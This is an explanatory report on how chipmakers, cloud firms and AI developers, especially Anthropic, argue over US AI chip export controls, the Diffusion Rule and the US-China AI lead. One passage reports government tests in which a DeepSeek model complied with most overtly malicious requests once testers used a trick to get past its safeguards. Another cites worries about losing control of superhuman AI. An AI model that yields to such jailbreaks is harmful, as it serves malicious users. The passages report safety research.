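# Corporate positions on AI export controls and national leadership in AI

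## What is controlled, and what each company sells

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) bar companies from sending certain chips, machines, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or customers without a government licence. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has rewritten the restrictions several times. The rules determine which customers a company may serve and which rivals may buy what they need, so the firms that design chips, run data centres and train AI models have debated them in essays, open letters and testimony to Congress. Some argue that strict controls keep democracies ahead in a technology with military uses. Others respond that controls give up a large market and push China to build its own chips. Nearly all of these firms stand to gain or lose money from the policies they recommend.

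### Who makes and uses AI chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which developers set during training by running enormous amounts of simple arithmetic over text, images and other data. This arithmetic divides well among many processors working in parallel. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the computing behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At full speed, a single H100, an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, would take about 16,000 years to do this, and 100,000 of them would take about two months. Chips that share a training run must also constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

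AI developers use computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments and serve finished models to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI's compute over the year was split about evenly between research and serving users. One million H100s would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

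Nvidia, based in California, is the leading designer of AI chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. AMD is its main American competitor. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei designs the Ascend series in China. Nvidia and AMD outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company).

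TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch firm. ASML's machines print microscopic circuit patterns onto the silicon wafers that manufacturers cut into chips (Nordqvist 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch government blocks their export to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, that block should in principle keep China from making the two most advanced generations of chips. ASML still sells China older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV).

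Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. All but Meta rent some of it out through cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent nearly all the compute they use, while Google and Meta train models on chips they own. Chinese companies, including the model developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. That is roughly a million H100 equivalents, in the same range as Anthropic alone was using. The estimate for China excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

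### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number and a technical description. An exporter finds the entry that matches its product and checks whether that entry requires a licence for the country of destination. It also checks the buyer against the Entity List, a list of foreign people and organisations whose activities BIS considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter applies for one and waits for a decision before shipping.

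BIS publishes the standard it will use to judge each class of licence application. Most exporters can expect a licence under a presumption of approval and a refusal under a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review in between. The same licence requirement can therefore work as a formality or as a ban, and a government can switch between them without changing the list of controlled items. Much of the lobbying over chips concerns this standard.

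American rules also cover goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US can control a chip made in Taiwan because its maker used American technology, software or equipment. Without that rule, controls on Nvidia would stop few shipments, since its chips don't need to pass through the United States.

Before 2022 the government relied mainly on listing particular Chinese firms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a gap in this approach. After BIS listed Huawei, the company sold its phone business, Honor, to a group backed by the Chinese state. BIS did not list Honor, so it could resume buying from American suppliers. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts commercial technology to military use, also made it hard for exporters to know who would end up using a product. The newer chip rules therefore depend on what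 a chip can do and which country it is going to. The government still restricts only a small percentage of American technology exports to China, according to a shorter briefing from the same service, also titled *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for advanced AI chips going to China and set a presumption of denial for most applications. The bureau justified the rule by saying that China uses such computing to design weapons, including nuclear weapons, to plan military operations and to surveil its own citizens.

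The 2022 rule covered chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scored 4,800 (300 × 16), as did a chip that performed 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

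Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that failed the second condition because their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

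The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and made a score of 4,800 enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, which for that score means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Three chips that score 1,600 each, for example, add up to 4,800. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density threshold would catch the A800 and H800.

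The 2023 rule also created a second class, below this top one, for weaker data-centre chips scoring at least 1,600 or 2,400, depending on their density. Exporters could use an exception for these chips if they notified BIS before shipping to China. The rule did not cover chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those for gaming computers, if they scored under 4,800.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, with a presumption of approval for most of them. BIS made the change in response to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. A buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China still faced a presumption of denial wherever it was. Remote access, meaning the rental of computing power in another country's data centre, was harder to deal with, and BIS only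 asked cloud companies and others for comments on it. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to regulate data centres worldwide with a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 had fewer processing cores than the H100 it was based on, but it kept fast memory and worked well for running trained models. The US government has since restricted exports of the H20, then licensed them again.

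Some of the room below the thresholds was deliberate, though the Congressional Research Service lists the modified chips among corporate workarounds. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* identifies three aims behind the two rules: to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, to keep it from making or finding substitutes, and to limit the damage to American firms by letting them keep selling less advanced products. The third aim gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below the thresholds. BIS and Nvidia disagreed about how capable those chips should be.

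### Three arguments about keeping a lead

Companies on every side say they want the United States, or democracies in general, to stay ahead in AI. Three arguments recur.

The *denial argument* is the claim that withholding chips or models from a rival country slows its AI development and preserves a lead over it. The argument depends on the rival being unable, for at least some years, to replace what it cannot buy.

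The *dependence argument* is the claim that selling to other countries preserves America's lead by keeping them reliant on American technology and depriving local rivals of customers. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), he has long complained that controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market.

The *democratic-lead argument* is the claim that the most powerful AI should be built first in democracies, because accountable governments are less likely to abuse it. It does not include a method for achieving that lead.

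Denial and dependence conflict over whether to sell a given chip to China. A policy can still combine them by treating chips differently, as the 2022 and 2023 rules tried to do by blocking the most powerful chips and allowing weaker ones. The democratic-lead argument is compatible with either approach. Someone who accepts it may want to cut off China's supply of chips, sell American chips widely in the rest of the world, or both.

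The denial and dependence arguments disagree about how fast Chinese suppliers would advance with and without American competition, and the available figures partly support each. Epoch AI finds that China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time, as the denial argument would predict. It also finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China after tighter rules interrupted sales of the H20, which fits the dependence argument, although the comparison uses the chips' rated speeds and real performance may differ. The dependence argument is also weak on Chinese motives. Beijing adopted a policy of building a complete semiconductor industry in 2014, eight years before the chip rules, and the Congressional Research Service points out that China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms catch up, which American sales might delay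 but not prevent.

ASML applies a version of the dependence argument to machines. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites the company's finance chief as saying that a bill before Congress would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology. In Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese makers of such machines are not a threat for now because they have made little progress and lack motivation. The two statements are consistent if access to ASML's products is what keeps that motivation low. Both come from a company that expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to be in China.

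### What each type of company stands to gain or lose

The last column of the table lists what we would expect companies to argue, based only on their type of business. These expectations are meant to be tested against what companies have actually argued. A match would not prove that money was the motive, since people can sincerely believe a position that also benefits them financially.

| Type of company | What it sells | China's place in its business | Expected effect of tighter controls on its revenue |
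|---|---|---|---|
| American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD) | AI chips | Customer; Huawei is a competitor | Lower |
| Chip manufacturers (TSMC) | Manufacturing of other firms' designs | Customer | Lower, unless other orders fill the factories |
| Makers of chip machinery (ASML) | Lithography machines and servicing | Customer; possible future competitor | Lower |
| Cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle) | Rented computing power | Customer for data centres abroad; Alibaba is a competitor | Mixed: fewer Chinese tenants, but more chips left to buy |
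| American model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta) | AI models and products that use them | Mainly a competitor | Higher or unchanged, unless the controls cover models too |
| Chinese model developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba) | AI models; in Alibaba's case also cloud services | Home market | Lower, because compute becomes scarcer |
| Chinese chip designers (Huawei) | AI chips | Home market | Higher at home, unless controls on machinery limit production |

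China also supplies inputs for advanced manufacturing. It has retaliated against American controls by restricting exports of germanium, gallium and rare-earth magnets, so a dispute over chips can hurt even a company that sells nothing in China.

Nvidia's expected loss is mostly future revenue. Its forecast of $130 billion for the quarter after October 2026 assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to the summary of its filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so stricter rules could hardly reduce the forecast, though looser ones could add to it. Nvidia's past sales to China are difficult to measure because it reports sales by billing location. In the quarter it reported in August 2025, customers billed in China accounted for $2.8 billion and customers billed in Singapore for $10.1 billion, but Nvidia said that the products behind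 the Singapore figure almost always shipped elsewhere. ASML has more current revenue at risk, though it expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, which might let it replace some of the lost Chinese orders.

Some companies belong in more than one row. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models on them, so a single rule can help one part of its business and hurt another. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models that anyone can download. The deal gives the chip company a direct stake in how governments treat such models.

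## Anthropic's essays in favour of chip controls

Anthropic rents its computing power and earns its money from the Claude models, so strict limits on chip sales to China cost it little and hold back some of its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for such limits since 2024 in essays, interviews and an op-ed. The company's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the same case. Amodei starts from the democratic-lead argument and uses the denial argument to explain how democracies can gain and keep the lead.

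Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mainly about the good that AI could do. The coalition would gain an advantage in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain, "scaling quickly", and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Amodei hoped that the coalition's opponents would eventually be better off joining it than competing with it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who opposes the plan, quotes the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

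By powerful AI he means what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he compared it to adding 10 million people to a country, all of them Nobel-level experts in every field. Taken together, his writings give an argument for chip controls with six premises:

1. AI models become more capable as developers put more computing power into training them.
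2. When training gets cheaper, developers use the savings to train better models, so they don't want fewer chips.
3. Within a few years, a company with millions of chips will be able to build powerful AI.
4. Powerful AI would bring military dominance, and an authoritarian government would use it for conquest and repression.
5. China cannot make enough competitive chips itself in that time.
6. Export controls can stop China from buying or smuggling enough of them.

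The argument depends on timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he called that "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

### Why cheaper training does not mean fewer chips

The premises about computing power rest on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. Amodei illustrates this with invented figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each further gain costs far more than the last, but Amodei thinks companies will keep paying, since another tenfold increase may raise a model from the level of an undergraduate to that of someone with a PhD.

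Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. If a new technique makes training twice as efficient, a model that scores 40% costs $5 million instead of $10 million. A company could save the other $5 million, or keep spending $10 million and get a model that scores about 46% (40 + 20 × log₁₀ 2). Amodei observes that companies choose the better model, and usually raise their budgets too, because a more intelligent system is worth so much more to them. Efficiency gains therefore move everyone along the curve faster without reducing the number of chips they want.

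This claim about demand would be wrong if customers stopped paying more for better models. Investors seemed to expect something like that in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Amodei called the fall baffling. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has since passed $100 billion a quarter, so he has been right on this point so far.

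### DeepSeek's $6 million model

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came close to the best American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek said it cost about $6 million to train. R1, released in January 2025, was V3 with a second stage of training that taught it to reason through problems step by step. Many commentators took the low training cost to mean that chip controls no longer mattered.

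Amodei replied that a model like V3 was to be expected at about that price. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a model of its quality would have cost half as much even without that decline. Together, these give an expected saving of about eightfold (4 × 2). If the American model had cost $48 million, for example, these two factors alone would bring the cost of a model like V3 down to $6 million.

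Amodei offers no measurement for the factor of two, and the fourfold rate is a guess. His team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving would be only about 3.4-fold, and V3 would be a bigger advance than he suggests. He thinks progress has sped up since then, and points out that the older estimate covered only algorithms, not hardware or engineering efficiency.

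Amodei found R1 less impressive than V3 as engineering. The second stage of R1's training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces what leads to correct answers. Companies had only just begun to spend money on this stage, so small budgets produced large gains and several companies could reach a similar level. He expected that to end as budgets rose.

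The $6 million was also a small part of what DeepSeek had spent. According to press reports that Amodei could not confirm, the company had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the main American developers had. He concluded that DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than theirs, and that its success did not show that controls had failed. But if DeepSeek had nearly as many chips as its rivals, its success is not evidence that controls work either.

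### Two worlds, and how many chips smugglers can hide

In the same essay, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, with both countries having powerful AI. He feared that China could then take the lead, even if the two countries started out equal, by directing more of its talent and money to military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. The United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

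He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. To rule out Chinese-made chips as an alternative, he quoted an op-ed he had just written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration. They wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's best, and that no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China, which suggested that Huawei was struggling to supply even its home market.

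The remaining objection was smuggling. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek reportedly had about 10,000 of the banned H100s, but that nobody had designed the controls to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion or even $10 billion. At the reported price of about $20,000 for each of DeepSeek's chips, a million would cost $20 billion and five million would cost $100 billion.

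The largest smuggling case that Anthropic cites in its 2028 paper fits this reasoning. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, which is more than Amodei's example but well below his limit. Companies that rent chips, however, have no need to hide it, because American law covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

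In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that rented chips worried him less than owned ones, because a supplier can cut off access instantly, whereas a company that owns chips can keep training new models. He also expected the Biden administration's short-lived rule on data centres abroad to limit such rentals. By May 2026, Anthropic was listing foreign data centres among the main loopholes in chip controls.

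China can also get chips with a licence. Amodei had wanted a ban on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, because it runs reasoning models well. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) objected when the Trump administration let sales resume. In January 2026, as Washington moved to allow sales of the stronger H200, Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

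In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei extends the comparison to attack the dependence argument. He writes that selling chips to China so that the world runs on American technology is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison goes further than his own reasoning, because a single warhead is dangerous, whereas a year earlier he had treated tens of thousands of chips as tolerable and millions as decisive. His case against the H200 therefore depends on how many China buys.

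### The 2028 paper

Anthropic's May 2026 paper updates the two worlds. In the scenario Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead growing. When an American developer releases a model with a major new ability in 2028, China doesn't have a similar one until 2029 or 2030.

In the scenario Anthropic fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Smuggled and rented chips, looser licensing and distillation have kept them close, and China's economy and armed forces have adopted AI quickly. Huawei and Alibaba also run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and sell cheap models that are good enough. Huawei can spare chips for export in this scenario because American chips meet much of the demand inside China. Nvidia's sales to China would then help Huawei win customers elsewhere,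 contrary to the dependence argument.

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans to argue that China can't make up the shortfall itself. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips, which would widen the gap, but Huawei or Nvidia could miss or beat its plans. Anthropic blames China's weak output on a lack of advanced lithography machines and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also notes that Beijing was spending on chips before the controls began, although the controls might still have intensified that effort.

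The paper asks American policymakers to:

- stop smuggling and the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment, and pay for more enforcement;
- punish distillation by Chinese developers, make clear that it is illegal, and help American companies share information about it;
- promote exports of American chips and models to the rest of the world.

The last request is a version of the dependence argument, since Anthropic says locking in American infrastructure now would deny Chinese companies a foothold abroad. Amodei objects to that argument only when someone uses it to justify sales to China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he returns to the coalition of 2024 and proposes that its members share chips and chipmaking tools freely with one another while denying them to adversaries. He supports two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH,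 as a start. He also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

All three requests would help Anthropic's business by leaving its Chinese competitors with less computing power, protecting its models from imitation and widening its market. Amodei denies having a commercial motive for wanting chip controls. In September 2025, he said that he was not trying to manipulate the chip market and that Anthropic was asking for the same restrictions at every level of the industry, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025).

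### What Chinese developers say holds them back

In July 2024, before DeepSeek released the models that made it famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was asked about raising money. He said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in the translation published in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* (2024). He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to less efficient model designs and training methods, and the other to poorer use of data.

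Amodei wrote six months later that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies. Both men could be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for its 2024 models but not for the much larger ones it wanted to build next.

Liang's more recent remarks are less clear-cut. In July 2026, a transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors leaked. Liang has not confirmed the recording, and Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In the translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), an investor asks about the later stages of training, on which American companies spend heavily. Liang replies that the gap there is mainly in high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips determine how fast China can close it. He expects Chinese developers to deal with most of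 the problem within a year. But he says elsewhere in the meeting that DeepSeek can't afford to label data on the American scale. He also thinks that China spreads its resources across too many companies building the same kind of model.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (2026) reports that Liang told the investors Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than larger Chinese internet companies received. He said those companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. These reported comments support one of Amodei's premises, because Huawei's chips were not DeepSeek's first choice, but weaken another, because DeepSeek could still get American chips despite the controls, at least in modest numbers.

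Anthropic quotes another unnamed Chinese executive, from a large cloud company, who called the effect of American chip supplies on Chinese AI "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling chips to China would speed up its AI without holding back its chipmakers. Chinese companies that want to buy American chips also have a reason to tell Washington that sales would do Huawei no harm.

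Liang made one point that helps critics of the controls. He told the investors that Chinese developers were better at keeping costs down, and said of their American rivals that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". Amodei had denied that controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. Anthropic's 2028 paper argues instead that scarcity can't produce enough efficiency to make up for missing chips. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which also need computing power, so the side with more chips should discover more too.

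### How far apart the two countries are

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five biggest American owners of computing power had about 14 times as much as Chinese companies are known to own. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its restrictions.

The gap in models is much smaller. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the United States led by "at least several months", but that such estimates were uncertain. According to ChinaTalk, Liang also expects the United States to stay ahead for now. China's share of the world's computing power has fallen, but the American lead in models has not clearly grown since DeepSeek's breakthrough.

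Amodei's fourfold figure allows a rough estimate of the lead. Suppose both countries find efficiencies at the same rate and American training runs use 11 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If runs stayed the same size, Chinese developers would match today's American models once the computing power needed to train them had fallen elevenfold, which takes about 21 months at a fourfold fall each year. But runs have been growing. If they also grow fourfold a year in both countries, the combined improvement is sixteenfold a year, and the lag shrinks to about 10 months. An 11-to-1 advantage therefore implies a lead of very roughly 10 to 21 months, close to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for and probably more than the lead it reports.

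Anthropic attributes the difference to evasion of the controls and to distillation. But followers may also need less computing power than leaders because they already know which methods work. The largest Chinese training runs may be closer in size to American ones than the national totals suggest, since a country can concentrate its chips on a few projects. If distillation is the main cause, tighter chip controls alone would not produce the promised lead, although Anthropic argues that they would help because distillation also takes computing power.

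### Whether the deadline is real

Two weeks after the 2028 paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised it in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded. The first is the arrival date of transformative AI, a technology he jokes is "always two years away from being two years away". Amodei's essay of January 2025 put it in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper puts it in 2028 without explaining the change.

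Amodei's prediction that American companies would have millions of chips was about right, judging by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. AI capabilities have also advanced quickly. In June 2026 Amodei noted that AI was writing most of the leading developers' code, though four years earlier it could barely write one sensible line. Developers of the Firefox browser, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

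In the June essay, Amodei expected powerful AI if scaling continued for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The midpoint of his forecast had moved from about the start of 2027 to about the end, a delay of roughly a year in 17 months, although the original window does not end for another year.

Ding's deeper objection is that a new capability takes time to become national power. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, Ding found that adoption took much longer. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

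If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the case for controls changes, because China would have time to build the independent chip industry that Amodei expects within 10 to 15 years, and controls might speed that up. Amodei had addressed slow adoption in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he was writing about jobs. He accepted that some businesses would take years to adopt AI, but thought this would only delay the effects, and that start-ups would replace slow companies. The Firefox example supports him for software, which people can change quickly. It is weak evidence about armies, which have to buy equipment and retrain people, and Ding adds that the example also showed that many of Firefox's defences were already fairly strong.

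Ding also objects to the choice between only two futures. He thinks it is a big leap from Chinese parity in AI to repression spreading around the world, and compares it to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. The two countries' products already mix. The American company Perplexity, for example, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Amodei accepts that democracies could misuse AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks them just behind the Chinese Communist Party among the actors who worry him, followed by other countries with large data centres and by AI companies. He wants to ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, but still wants democracies to build powerful AI first.

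### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Tegmark's objection to the coalition is that nobody yet knows how to control AI that is smarter than people. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that if the West races to build it, China will race too, both will cut corners on safety, and whoever finishes first will lose control of what they have built. He therefore calls it a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. He wants each country to set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards, but could not deploy human-level general AI until they knew how to control it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself, because advocates of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate its benefits and neglect the alternatives.

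ChinaTalk's interviewer raised the worry about racing with Amodei in February 2025. He agreed that it was in tension with his wish to stay ahead, and offered export controls as a partial solution. Slowing a rival down can keep a country ahead while leaving it more time for safety than speeding up would. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead, whereas if the two countries were level, neither could stop without falling behind.

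Amodei told ChinaTalk that a lead over China of more than two years was not feasible, and Anthropic now puts the lead at several months or more, so a six-month delay could use up most of it. American companies also compete with one another, and the lead gives none of them a reason to wait. Amodei argues that a single law can bind all of these companies, which is not possible with two rival states. In June 2026 he proposed a law that would require outside testing of the most capable models and let the government block their release. Without such a law, chip controls would give companies time for safety work but would not require them to do it.

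Anthropic's 2028 paper gives evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors. This evidence supports Anthropic's preference for who should lead, but it doesn't show whether trying to stay ahead makes the leader more careful.

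Ding is not convinced that it does. He cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues of how the number of competing teams affects risk. In one version of their model, extra teams increase risk when capability is low and reduce it when capability is high. He also warns that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety, including on checks built into chips that could help verify an agreement. Anthropic says in its paper that it supports talks with Chinese experts and that they will go best when the United States has a large lead, but it does not discuss how the controls might reduce cooperation.

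Amodei expects little from cooperation. He told ChinaTalk that American officials had found little interest in China when they tried to discuss AI safety, and that treaties might make things 10% safer, which would still be worthwhile. He thought only very strong evidence of a threat to every country could persuade two competing superpowers to stop, and said that people who want a pause should look for that evidence first.

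## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had covered AI chip exports to China and a limited group of other countries. The Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, and set out quotas and exceptions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before that deadline, so they never had to follow the quotas. Before the withdrawal was announced, Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic published positions on the rule.

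BIS had two main worries. Chinese companies were still buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover, and large clusters of chips, which can train the most advanced models, might end up in places where theft or misuse was likely. Small numbers of chips in those places mattered much less, so BIS limited the quantity.

### How the rule would have rationed chips

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which companies called tiers. The first tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The existing strict controls stayed in place for the third tier, which included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The middle tier was every other country, including India, Brazil, Mexico, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.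 In *America Last*, a post on Oracle's blog, Glueck (2025) counts 23 countries in the third tier and about 143 in the middle one.

Chips could reach a middle-tier country in four main ways:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer without a parent company in the third tier | About 1,700 a year per buyer |
| Ordinary licence | Other buyers | About 50,000 for the whole country up to the end of 2027, or 100,000 if its government gave security assurances |
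| National validated end user | A company that met BIS's security standards | About 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Universal validated end user | A first-tier company that met the standards | 25% of the company's computing power across the whole middle tier, and 7% in any one country |

BIS defined these limits as totals of chips' performance scores, using the same measure as its 2022 and 2023 rules. An H100 scores about 16,000 (roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second × 16). The country quota of 790 million is therefore about 50,000 H100s, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure. Licence applications had a presumption of approval until a country reached its quota, after which BIS would refuse them.

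BIS intended the higher limits for national validated end users to let companies build large data centres, but not ones big enough to train the most advanced models. It estimated how big a cluster that training would require and set the limits about 12 months behind the estimate.

American cloud companies would mostly have used the last route and would also have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s, for example, could have put up to 1 million abroad. Up to 500,000 of those could have gone to the middle tier, with no more than 140,000 in any one country.

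### The small-order exception

A buyer in a middle-tier country could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and without using up the country's quota. Anthropic valued an order of that size at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 a chip. Ten buyers who each stayed just under the limit could have imported nearly 17,000 chips, worth about $400 million. Because the allowance renewed each calendar year, the same ten buyers could have imported about 51,000 chips between 2025 and 2027, slightly more than the quota for a country.

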